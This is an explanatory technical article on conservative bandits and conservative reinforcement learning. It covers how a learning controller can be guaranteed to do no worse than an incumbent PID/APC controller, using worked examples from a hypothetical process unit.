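# Guarantees that a learning controller does no worse than the controller it replaces

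## What does it mean to promise that a new controller will not do worse?

A baseline-relative guarantee is a mathematical promise that a learning controller will do no worse than the controller it replaces, up to a stated allowance. A learning controller works out its decisions from data, while a conventional one follows rules and settings an engineer chose beforehand. To find better decisions, it usually has to try unfamiliar ones, and some of those lose money. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) give the example of an imaginary company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. They say factory production is similar, because the people who run a process often consider large departures from established practice too dangerous.

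### The plant and the incumbent controller

In control engineering, the plant is the equipment being controlled, such as a reactor or a chiller. The controller reads measurements from the plant and adjusts something in response, usually a valve or a motor speed. The setpoint is the value a measured quantity should stay at, such as 80 °C in a reactor.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. A PID controller takes the gap between measurement and setpoint and adds up three corrections: one proportional to the present gap, one to the gap accumulated over time, and one to the speed at which the gap is changing. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), PID is so common because most chemical processes run close to a steady state, where a simple linear approximation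 of their behaviour is good enough, and because PID is easy to put into practice.

A PID loop holds a setpoint but does not choose it. Advanced process control (APC) sits above the loops and moves their setpoints towards the unit's economic optimum. It is usually model predictive control, which uses a model to forecast the plant's behaviour, finds the best sequence of moves within the limits, carries out only the first move and then repeats the calculation. On units without APC, operators adjust the setpoints by hand. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule from the rewards that follow its actions. It could be used at either level. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses it to tune or extend PID loops and other work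 that uses it to schedule the loops' setpoints.

The incumbent controller is whatever runs the plant now. On a real unit, that may be a set of PID loops under an APC layer, plus an operator who switches the APC layer off when the feed changes. To prove theorems, researchers model the incumbent as a simpler baseline policy, a rule whose average performance they know or can estimate. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) assume for simplicity that the learner knows the baseline's performance, reasoning that it can be estimated from historical data.

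### The same plant as a learning problem

A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use "feedback controller" and "policy" interchangeably in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The state is the condition of the plant at a given time, and the reward is a single number per time step, such as margin, that the learner tries to maximise. Control engineers more often minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

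Bloor and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose state consists of its temperature and a concentration, each low, medium or high. If the temperature is medium and the controller selects high coolant flow, the reactor moves to low temperature with 90% probability and, because of some disturbance, stays in the same state with 10% probability. A Markov decision process completely describes such a problem by specifying the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. The probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the plant got there.

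Many guarantees compare policies by their value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses the standard definition of value, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor below 1 once for every step into the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per shift, a policy that earns 100 every shift has a value of 100 / (1 − 0.99), or 10,000.

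### A unit with three shifts a day

A hypothetical process unit runs three shifts a day. Under the incumbent controller, it earns an average margin of 100 units per shift, with a standard deviation of 8. A proposed alternative has never been run on this unit, and it might earn 104 per shift or it might earn 70. The arithmetic below assumes that shifts are independent and margins are normally distributed, though conditions at most plants are less favorable.

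One of the two possible errors is much easier to notice than the other. If the alternative would earn 104 and the plant never tries it, the plant gives up 4 units a shift, or 4,380 over a year of 1,095 shifts. This loss goes unnoticed because a difference of 4 is half a standard deviation, which a week's ordinary variation hides. If the plant tries the alternative and it earns 70, everybody notices the drop of 30, which is almost four standard deviations.

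Learning algorithms are usually judged by their regret, the reward lost by not having used the best available policy from the start. Wu and colleagues count an agent as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can meet that standard and still lose a lot early on. A learner that runs the 70-unit alternative for its first 20 shifts, then returns to the incumbent for good, has a regret of 600 that never grows again. It has learned well by this measure, but the plant has lost six shifts' worth of margin in the first week. A baseline-relative guarantee is meant to rule out such early losses.

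### Over what period is the controller no worse?

Wu and colleagues promise a minimum running total. After every round, the learner's total reward must be at least (1 − alpha) times what the baseline would have earned over the same rounds, where alpha is the fraction of the baseline's total that the learner is allowed to lose. With alpha at 0.1, the minimum in the example is 90 after one shift, 180 after two and 270 after three.

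Garcelon and colleagues consider that condition too strict for many uses and also study a version that applies only at checkpoints, as when a manager looks at the figures every few days. This gives the learner time to recover from a poor choice before the next check. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead require performance to meet the floor in every episode, meaning each complete run of the task. A surplus from earlier episodes therefore cannot make up for a later shortfall. They argue that if a robot damages itself while learning to walk, a good average over many walks is no help.

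The choice matters even within one day. Suppose the plant runs the alternative for one of three shifts, and the alternative turns out to be the kind that earns 70. The table gives the expected margins in shift order.

| Promise, with a floor of 90 per shift | Day of 100, 100, 70 | Day of 70, 100, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, after every shift | Kept, with nothing to spare | Broken after the first shift |
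| Running total, at the end of the day | Kept, with nothing to spare | Kept, with nothing to spare |
| Each shift by itself | Broken | Broken |

A different kind of promise applies when the plant installs a replacement once and leaves it alone. There is no learning period to protect, so the promise compares the long-run performance of two fixed policies. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) states it in terms of value, which gives more weight to the near future. Other work uses the plain long-run average, called the gain. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues object to this measure in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) because the gain may be far from what a policy earns over any particular stretch of time. For example, a replacement could average 104 units a shift in the long run, against the old controller's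 100, after a first month at 70. A promise about the gain would hold throughout, even though the plant would need 675 further shifts, or 225 days, to make up the 2,700 units lost in that month.

### Expected margin and the margin in the accounts

Every figure in the table is an expected margin, and the plant's actual margin varies from shift to shift. The incumbent's margin has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, so it falls below 90 in about one shift in ten. No controller with that much variation could guarantee an actual margin of at least 90 in every shift. A policy with an expected margin of 95 satisfies a floor of 90 in the sense of Li and colleagues, but with the same variation its actual margin falls below 90 in about 27% of shifts.

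In their reinforcement-learning paper, Garcelon and colleagues consider the options for a running total. One is to require that the learner's realised total always stay above the chosen fraction of the baseline's. They show that no learner can guarantee this, because even the best possible policy may have an unlucky run. Allowing for luck would require extra slack that grows with the square root of time, and they object to that growth. In the example, the standard deviation of the total margin is 8 after one shift, about 76 after a month of 90 shifts and about 265 after a year, though as a share of the total it falls from 8% to about a quarter of one per cent. The distinction between expected and realised margin therefore matters a great deal for one shift but hardly at all for annual accounts.

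One could instead average over everything that might have happened, including the other choices the learner would have made had the measurements come out differently, but a plant has only one history and cannot estimate that average from it. Garcelon and colleagues compromise by comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner actually ran with the expected reward of running the baseline from the beginning. This removes the effect of luck in the rewards, and the learner can check the condition from its own data. However, a plant can still have a bad month in its accounts while the promise holds, and nobody can tell from the accounts alone whether the controller or chance was responsible.

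### Probability and slack

A learner computes its policies from data that are partly random, so the guarantees hold only with a stated probability, the confidence level, written 1 − delta. Delta is the maximum probability that the guarantee fails, not the chance of a bad shift. In the condition of Li and colleagues, a single delta covers all the episodes together. With delta at 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the learner ever runs a policy whose expected reward is below the floor. The guarantee doesn't limit how large the loss can be if that happens.

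*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) illustrates delta with an experiment. Its procedure adopts a new policy only after certifying that it beats the baseline, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the procedure returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of cases. A plant manager who runs the procedure once, on one set of records, cannot tell from the certificate whether the new policy is one of those failures.

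Most guarantees for a one-time replacement also allow some slack, written zeta. Galesloot and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the value of the new policy is at least the value of the baseline minus zeta. Zeta is in units of value, so it has to be converted to an amount per shift before anyone can judge its size. At a discount factor of 0.99, a zeta of 500 amounts to 5 units a shift, so a replacement that averages 95 would meet the condition. The field calls this safe policy improvement, but Galesloot and colleagues point out that, because of the slack, the new policy does not necessarily improve on the baseline.

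### Stability and safety limits are separate matters

"Safe" also has a different meaning in that phrase than it does to a plant engineer. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect for safety constraints. A controller can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

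Schoellig and colleagues distinguish between the objective, stability and safety. The objective is what the controller optimises, such as energy use. Stability means that a plant that starts near an equilibrium stays near it and, in the stronger version, returns to it. Safety means that the plant stays within its limits over time, so a reactor that is still below its temperature limit is already unsafe if full cooling can no longer keep it there.

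Limits also come in different strengths. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three kinds of constraint: hard constraints, which the system always satisfies; probabilistic constraints, which it satisfies with a given probability; and soft constraints, which discourage violations through a penalty. A baseline-relative guarantee provides none of these unless the method has the limit built in. Learning does not provide them by default either. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently address stability, and Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for methods that learn a policy without a model of the plant.

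In the example, a controller could hold every temperature and pressure within limits and still earn only 70 because it uses far too much cooling. Another could earn 104 by running closer to a pressure limit and exceeding it once a month. Unless the reward includes a penalty for exceeding the limit, the second controller satisfies any promise about margin. Galesloot and colleagues also separate performance from safety in their method, using safe policy improvement for performance and a shield, which removes risky actions from the policy's choices, for unsafe states.

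The term "safe policy improvement" can confuse a buyer because it has more than one meaning. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different problem, in which the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected violation of a constraint below a tolerance, alpha, that the user declares. An alpha of 0.1 limits constraint violations but not the loss of margin.

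### Two ways to make the promise

Researchers have developed two kinds of method for making promises about reward. Conservative exploration lets the learner work on the live plant under a cap on its losses. The first such methods were conservative bandits, which treat each decision as if it had no effect on the conditions for the next. Safe policy improvement computes a replacement from logged data and certifies it before it runs. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, does this by copying the baseline wherever there are too few data. Learning on the live plant puts margin at risk, but the learner can choose which actions to try. Working from logs loses no production, but the logs must be varied enough to judge actions that the incumbent seldom took. Garcelon and colleagues warn that this often requires a baseline that explored a good deal itself.

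## How does a conservative bandit keep cumulative losses within a budget?

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. In the running example, the arms are the incumbent controller and the alternative, and each shift is one round. A conservative bandit also requires the learner's total reward to stay above a minimum, so the learner has to build up a surplus with the incumbent before it can try the alternative.

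Wu and colleagues set a floor of (1 − alpha) × mu0 × t on the total reward through round t, where mu0 is the incumbent's mean reward per round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead applies a floor to each round separately.

### The loss budget and Conservative UCB

The loss budget is the distance between the learner's total and the floor:

budget after t rounds = (sum of the mean rewards of the arms played) − (1 − alpha) × mu0 × t

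With alpha at 0.05 and an incumbent that yields 100 units per shift, the floor rises by 95 each shift. An incumbent shift therefore adds 5 to the budget. A trial shift adds 9 if the alternative's mean is 104 and removes 25 if that mean is 70.

The learner doesn't know the alternative's mean, so it cannot calculate this budget exactly. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, works with a pessimistic estimate. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard bandit method that favours whichever arm could plausibly be the best. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

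1. It calculates a confidence interval for each alternative's mean from the rewards seen so far.
2. It picks the optimistic arm, which is the one whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. It calculates what the budget would be if it played that arm, valuing every trial, past and proposed, at the lower end of the arm's current interval.
4. It plays the optimistic arm if the result is zero or more, and the incumbent otherwise.

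### Nineteen shifts before the first trial

At the start, the only information about the alternative is that its mean reward is not negative, so the lower end of its interval is zero. The table shows the step 3 calculation for several possible dates of the first trial.

| First trial in shift | Incumbent's total before it | Value given to the trial | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95 | −95 |
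| 10 | 900 | 0 | 950 | −50 |
| 19 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,805 | −5 |
| 20 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 | 0 |

A trial shift that earned nothing would use 95 units of budget, and each incumbent shift adds 5, so 19 incumbent shifts must come first. In general, the wait is (1 − alpha) / alpha shifts, which is 9 at an alpha of 0.1 and 99 at an alpha of 0.01. The wait does not depend on the incumbent's margin, which cancels out.

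The algorithm's next choice depends on the result of the first trial shift. With delta at 0.05, the simpler of the paper's two interval formulas, scaled to the example's standard deviation of 8, gives an interval of plus or minus 19.6 around that result. If the shift earned 104, the interval runs from 84.4 to 123.6. A second trial would leave a budget of 1,900 + 2 × 84.4 − 1,995, or about 74, so the algorithm goes ahead. As long as the results keep averaging 104, the budget stays above 60 and the plant never goes back to the incumbent. Over the 19 shifts it waited, the plant earned 76 units less margin than it could have with the alternative.

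If the first trial shift earns 70, the whole interval lies below 100, so the incumbent becomes the optimistic arm and the algorithm runs it from then on. The plant loses 30 units, compared with 600 for a learner that runs the poor alternative for 20 shifts.

The trace is short because the noise is small compared with the margin. If the standard deviation were 60 and results averaged 104, the lower end of the interval would stay at zero until the sixth trial. Each of the first six trial shifts would then need 19 incumbent shifts, for a total of 120 shifts including the trials, or 40 days.

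### The price of the constraint

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, Conservative UCB keeps to the floor in every round and has a regret after n rounds of order

√(nKL) + KL / (alpha × mu0)

Here K is the number of alternatives, L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n, and the rewards are scaled so that every mean lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary UCB has regret on the order of the first term. The second term is the extra regret due to the constraint, and halving alpha doubles it. In a more detailed version of the bound, this extra regret is small when the incumbent is close to the best arm and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner discards the poor alternatives quickly and loses little during the rounds it spends on the incumbent.

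The paper compares this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which runs the incumbent until the budget is large enough to cover ordinary UCB's worst-case regret over the whole period, then runs UCB without further checks. Suppose UCB's worst-case regret after m shifts is 60 × √m units. Over a year of 1,095 shifts that is about 1,985 units, so if the budget grows by 5 units a shift, the plant would have to run the incumbent for 397 shifts before trying anything else. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the constraint multiplies BudgetFirst's regret by 1 / (alpha × mu0) but only adds a term to Conservative UCB's regret.

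Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of that penalty to a loose calculation of the required budget. UCB's learning losses grow with the square root of the number of trials, while the allowance of 5 units a shift grows linearly and eventually overtakes them. In the example, the shortfall after m trials, 60√m − 5m, never exceeds 180 units. A plant could accumulate that much allowance in 36 shifts, whether it plans to operate for one year or ten.

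However, Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that respects the floor will, in some environment, have a regret of at least order K / (alpha × mu0), even if the floor applies only at the end of the period. According to Yang and colleagues, the proof covers only incumbents that are far from optimal compared with the allowance. The incumbent's gap to the best arm, divided by that gap plus alpha × mu0, must be at least 0.9. In the example this ratio is 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.44, so the proof does not apply. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that does cover such cases. It multiplies K / (alpha × mu0) by the same ratio, so the constraint adds almost no regret for a plant whose incumbent is nearly optimal.

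### A simulation with five arms

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with a default arm whose mean reward was 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They first compared different values of alpha over 10,000 rounds, then fixed alpha at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Each data point is an average of about 4,000 runs.

Conservative UCB had higher regret than ordinary UCB when alpha was small, but it did nearly as well over long periods. A version that had to estimate the default arm's mean did only slightly worse than one that was given it. BudgetFirst spent a long time building its budget before it explored. The experiments also included Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that protects only the final total. Its regret was low because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds, so it would not protect a plant during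 the first weeks.

### When conditions change from shift to shift

In the basic bandit, each arm has one fixed mean reward. A plant's margin also depends on conditions the operator can see in advance, such as the feed grade or the weather. Bandit researchers call these conditions the context. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the context and the action, with unknown weights. One trial therefore also provides information about other actions and contexts.

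Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights instead of a separate interval for each arm. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and plays it only if the running total would stay above the floor under the least favourable ones. The floor changes with the context, since the baseline may earn 110 on good feed and 90 on bad. The algorithm provably plays the baseline only a finite number of times, so the extra loss from the constraint stops growing.

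In a simulation with 100 actions, each described by four features, the tenth-best action served as the baseline. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the conservative algorithm's cumulative reward never fell below the floor. The unconstrained version fell below it in a significant share of rounds, especially when alpha, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the algorithm may lose, was small.

Later papers relax the assumptions about what the learner observes and the form of the reward function. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers a learner that has only a forecast of the context, such as a farmer who chooses seed before knowing the season's weather. The algorithm averages each action's features over the forecast and then applies the same kind of check. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) predicts the outcome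 with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, which suits a plant better if its response bends sharply near a limit.

### Less cautious checks

Conservative UCB often stays with the incumbent longer than the constraint requires. Garcelon and colleagues showed this in their bandit paper by simulating a version that used the true budget instead of an estimate. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, whereas the real algorithm's was much higher. Most of the extra regret therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, and little came from the constraint itself.

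Their first change is to count the rewards the trials earned, minus a single allowance for luck, instead of valuing each arm's trials at the lower end of its own interval. Bad luck on one arm tends to offset good luck on another, so the single allowance is smaller than the sum of separate ones. For four alternatives with 25 trials each, it is about half that sum. Their second change applies when the optimistic arm fails the check. The original algorithm then returns to the incumbent, while theirs first looks for another arm that passes and might still beat the incumbent.

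The paper tests both changes on 70 simulated ten-arm problems with alpha at 0.05, and reports the problem on which its method helped least. On that problem, the new budget check alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of arm alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. The method's worst-case bound is no better than the earlier one, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

They also show how to use the looser promise that applies only at checkpoints. The algorithm calculates whether running the incumbent until the next checkpoint would bring the total back above the floor. With a checkpoint every 90 shifts and alpha at 0.05, the example plant could start with four trial shifts in a row, taking just over a day, even if all four earned nothing. The remaining 86 incumbent shifts would gain 430 units relative to the floor, more than the 380 needed to make up the shortfall.

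### A floor under the actual reward

All these guarantees concern expected reward. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee with certainty that the reward the learner actually receives never falls below the required minimum. Their guarantee is meant for users such as an asset manager who has promised a minimum return.

Their check needs no confidence intervals. Before each trial, the algorithm takes the total received so far, assumes the trial will earn zero, and goes ahead only if the total would still meet the floor. In the example, the first trial again comes in shift 20. If it earns 70, the budget falls from 95 to 70, and the plant needs five more incumbent shifts before it can run another trial. If it earns 104, the budget rises to 104 and a second trial can follow immediately. The method can work with any standard bandit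 algorithm, and the extra regret it causes provably does not grow with time.

The certainty depends on assuming that no reward is ever negative and that the default arm gives a known constant reward. According to the paper, a default reward within a known range above zero would also do. A process unit fits these assumptions poorly. In the example, the incumbent's first shift falls below the floor of 95 about 27% of the time, before the learner has tried anything.

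### Rewards below zero

The 19-shift wait is enough only if a trial shift earns at least zero on average. If the alternative could average −200, perhaps because it might shut the unit down and spoil a batch, the wait would be 59 shifts. Without a known lower bound on the alternative's average, no wait is long enough to guarantee the budget. If engineers could show that the alternative averages at least 60, the wait would be only 7 shifts.

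The loss that alpha permits also depends on what the plant counts as reward. If a shift brings in 1,000 in revenue and has 900 in fixed costs, an alpha of 0.05 permits an average loss of 5 per shift when the reward is margin and 50 when it is revenue. If the reward is negative energy use, the formula fails. An incumbent that uses 1,000 kWh a shift has a reward of −1,000, and 95% of that is −950, a minimum that the incumbent itself cannot meet. Deb and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the learner's total cost to (1 + alpha) times the baseline's.

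Another option is a fixed allowance, such as the initial reserve that *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) adds to the budget. A reserve of 95 units would let the example plant start its first trial at once, but management would have to accept a possible loss of that size beyond the usual 5%. *SHPRR* (2026) uses a fixed budget to limit the total shortfall of actual rewards against the incumbent's mean, and never runs the incumbent during the trial. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) bounds the expected loss against the baseline by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time, but it requires a baseline that plays each arm some of the time, which an ordinary control loop does not do.

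### A baseline that is unknown or drifts

Most of the proofs assume that the baseline mean is known. When it is unknown, Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimates it while running, which raises one constant in their regret bound from 6 to 7.

Records of the incumbent are much less useful for judging alternatives. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that these records may reveal the unknown weights only in the directions the incumbent explored. Cheng measured the effect in a simulation with 20 past observations followed by 200 live rounds. An algorithm with a fairly efficient budget check fell back on the baseline in 19% of rounds when the past data were varied, and in 92% when they came only from the baseline. Revaluing all earlier decisions as the estimates improved reduced those figures to 0.5% and 12%. Past data also do not add to the budget in Cheng's method, so a plant that has run well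 for ten years still starts with only its reserve.

Drift is harder to handle. Suppose that prices improve and the incumbent would now earn 110 a shift, while the algorithm still uses 100. An alternative that earns 104 appears to add 9 units to the budget every shift. But the true floor is now 104.5, so each shift the plant loses half a unit of budget and gives up 6 units of margin. A contextual bandit can correct for this if prices are among its features, but slow, unmeasured fouling would cause the same error. Wu and colleagues also study a setting in which the alternatives' rewards may change arbitrarily, but the default arm's reward stays fixed even there. In that setting, the regret that the constraint adds to their bound grows with 1 / alpha² instead of 1 / alpha. Cheng's experiments do not cover drifting conditions.

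A bandit ignores any effect one round has on the next, so its budget is calculated as if the incumbent will earn its usual 100 in the shift right after a trial. That shift may earn less if the trial has left a reactor too hot or a storage tank empty. Garcelon and colleagues warn in their reinforcement-learning paper that returning to the incumbent may then fail to rebuild the budget straight away.

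## How is the budget kept when an action changes the plant's later state?

In their reinforcement-learning paper, Garcelon and colleagues adapt the loss budget to a plant whose later state depends on earlier actions, so that the existing controller starts from the state in which the last trial left the plant.

### A trial that fouls a heat exchanger

Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the plant tries the alternative once, in shift 20, before returning to the incumbent. The alternative earns 104 in that shift by running a heat exchanger hotter than usual, which leaves a deposit on the tubes. Because of the deposit, the incumbent earns 90 a shift instead of 100 until the next cleaning, which is 30 shifts away.

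| After shift | Exchanger | Budget if every incumbent shift counts as 100 | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Clean | 95 | 95 |
| 20 (trial) | Fouled | 104 | 104 |
| 30 | Fouled | 154 | 54 |
| 40 | Fouled | 204 | 4 |
| 41 | Fouled | 209 | −1 |
| 50 | Fouled, cleaned before the next shift | 254 | −46 |
| 60 | Clean | 304 | 4 |

The floor keeps rising by 95 a shift, because the incumbent would have kept the exchanger clean if nobody had interrupted it. Each shift the incumbent runs on the fouled exchanger therefore takes 5 units from the budget instead of adding 5. The plant drops below the floor a week after the trial and stays there for 19 shifts.

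The trial gained 4 units and then lost 300. A bandit records only the gain, so it would rate the alternative above the incumbent and try it again.

### Gain and bias

Garcelon and colleagues split a policy's expected reward into two parts. The gain is its long-run average reward per step. The bias of a state is the total amount by which the policy's reward differs from that average because it started there. In the example, the incumbent's gain is 100. Its bias is 0 with a clean exchanger and −300 with a newly fouled one, since it will lose 10 units in each of the next 30 shifts. The two parts combine as follows:

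expected total over t steps = t × gain + bias of the first state − expected bias of the last state

After ten shifts on the fouled exchanger, the remaining loss is 200. The formula gives 1,000 − 300 + 200, or 900, which equals ten shifts at 90 each.

The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, here 300. A policy's expected total over t steps is within one span of t × gain, wherever the policy starts and ends. A learner can therefore put limits on the expected total without predicting which states the plant will pass through.

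### Optimistic plans and a pessimistic check

The algorithm in the paper, CUCRL2, adds a budget check to UCRL2, a standard method that plans with the most favourable model the data allow. It works in runs of several steps, and the plant is not reset between them. Before each run, CUCRL2 does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from all the data so far, including data from the incumbent, and puts confidence intervals around them. Any model within the intervals counts as plausible.
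2. It looks for the policy with the highest gain under any plausible model, and proposes that policy.
3. It calculates the lowest gain the proposed policy could have under any plausible model.
4. It checks whether the budget would stay at or above zero on pessimistic assumptions.
5. It runs the proposed policy if the check succeeds, and the incumbent if it fails.

For each past run, the check subtracts (1 − alpha) times the incumbent's gain from the gain of the policy used, multiplies the difference by the run's length, subtracts that policy's span, and adds the result to the total. The algorithm knows the incumbent's gain and span, and uses pessimistic estimates for every other policy. It also deducts (1 − alpha) times the incumbent's span once, because the incumbent might have started from its best state. This follows the paper's appendix; the formula in the main text omits the factor (1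 − alpha) for past runs.

The check must also account for the length of the proposed run, which UCRL2 does not fix in advance. CUCRL2 therefore limits each run to one step more than the previous one. If the proposed policy might lose budget, the check assumes the run will reach this limit.

### From 19 shifts to eleven years

In the heat-exchanger example, an incumbent run of n shifts adds 5n − 300 to the calculated budget, so any run shorter than 60 shifts reduces it. The first run lasts one shift, and each later run can be at most one shift longer than the one before. If runs grow as fast as the rule allows and the alternative might earn nothing, the first trial of the alternative comes after 158 incumbent runs. These take 12,561 shifts, or about eleven and a half years, compared with 19 shifts for the bandit.

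Most of this wait comes from deducting the span again for every run, even when the incumbent carries on. Consecutive incumbent runs count as one long run, so a single deduction would be enough. With that change, a one-shift trial could start after 136 shifts. An engineer who knew exactly how large the loss from fouling would be would need 49 shifts, enough to build a budget of 245 units, with 95 to cover a trial that earned nothing and 150 to cover the 30 shifts after it.

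The check includes no separate allowance for the incumbent's losses when the incumbent resumes control of the plant. The earlier deductions more than cover those losses in this case.

### The price in regret

Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 stays above the floor and its regret grows with the square root of time, the same rate as UCRL2. However, the constraint costs more than it does in a bandit. A conservative bandit may need the incumbent for only a limited number of rounds, whereas here the bound on incumbent steps keeps growing. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, it is

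(D + U) × √(SAT) / (alpha × g) + S²A × (D + U)² / (alpha × g)²

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps and g the incumbent's gain, with rewards scaled to at most 1. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when each trip uses its fastest policy. U is the longest expected travel time between any two states under any policy. Each step under the incumbent loses reward equal to the optimal gain minus g.

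UCRL2's bound contains D but not U. U appears because the check requires pessimistic estimates, and the paper leaves open whether any method could avoid U.

The bound is far too loose to estimate how long a plant would depend on the incumbent. With only two states and two actions, D and U both at 30 shifts, and alpha and delta both at 0.05, the paper's constants give a limit of more than 16 billion incumbent shifts in the first year, which has 1,095 shifts. The guarantee about the floor does not depend on this limit.

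The problem is easier when every episode starts afresh, as in a batch reactor that operators empty and clean each time, because damage doesn't carry over to the next episode. Garcelon and colleagues show that in this setting the number of episodes run by the incumbent controller grows only logarithmically. Yang, Wu and colleagues later found an algorithm for the same setting. According to a comparison by Li and colleagues, its regret matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the extra regret from the constraint does not grow with the number of episodes.

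### Simulations of stock and maintenance

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items and places an order each month. The incumbent's gain was 0.565, and the optimal gain was 0.603. They compared several values of alpha over 100 repetitions of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 often did, especially when alpha was small. CUCRL2 learned more slowly at first because it had to follow the incumbent while it built a budget.

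A harder test, closer to the fouling example, used a system whose components wear out and share a load, with 121 states and four actions. The incumbent replaced components once they reached a certain level of wear, but chose a random action 30% of the time. Its gain was 0.82, and the optimum was 0.89. With alpha at 0.001, UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 was never below the floor.

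In a third simulation, where a learner had to cross a small grid without falling into a pit, the unconstrained method broke the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

These results support the budget check, but at three steps a day, 140,000 steps would take a plant 128 years. The experiments with CUCRL2 also re-evaluated past policies as new data arrived. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the regret proof does not cover it.

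### The assumptions on a process unit

CUCRL2 needs a finite list of states, but a process unit has continuous temperatures, flows and concentrations. Dividing each of ten measurements into five bands would give almost ten million states. Wider bands would reduce that number but could put a clean exchanger and a slightly fouled one in the same state, which would hide the effect the method has to learn.

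The paper also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. This rules out permanent damage, such as a poisoned catalyst that no control action can restore. It also rules out an incumbent that never enters some bad state, like the one in the example, which never fouls a clean exchanger. If it fouled one once in 10,000 shifts on average, it would satisfy the assumption, but U would be at least 10,000 shifts and the bound would be even looser.

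The third assumption is that the incumbent's gain and bias are known. A plant's records may give a good estimate of the gain, but they cover the bias only in conditions the incumbent has operated in. If the exchanger has always been clean, the records do not show what the incumbent earns with a fouled one. When gain and bias are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them from its learned model, using the highest plausible value for the floor and the lowest plausible value for its own total. The paper calls this approach very pessimistic.

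### Judging policies without a model of the plant

In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) estimate each policy's total reward directly from recorded episodes, so they don't need the list of states. They use off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy with data that other policies produced.

Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, uses importance sampling. If a recorded episode was twice as likely under the proposed policy as under the mix of policies that produced the data, its reward counts double. The plant's transition probabilities are the same under both and cancel out, so the learner doesn't have to estimate them. The algorithm caps very large weights, which would otherwise let a few episodes dominate the estimate. It then subtracts a margin for error from each policy's estimate and compares the sum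 with the floor.

This method works with continuous states and actions, and its regret bound matches that of the unconstrained version, but it requires every episode to have the same length and start from the same state, or from a random state drawn from the same distribution. These conditions remove the inherited-state problem by assumption, so the method does not cover a continuous unit that is never reset.

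The policies also have to overlap, so that each could plausibly have produced the others' data. An ordinary PID loop always responds the same way to the same measurements, so its records don't show what a different response would do. One version of COPTIMIST avoids this problem by drawing the controller's settings at random before each episode. A plant could do something similar by varying its PID settings slightly from batch to batch.

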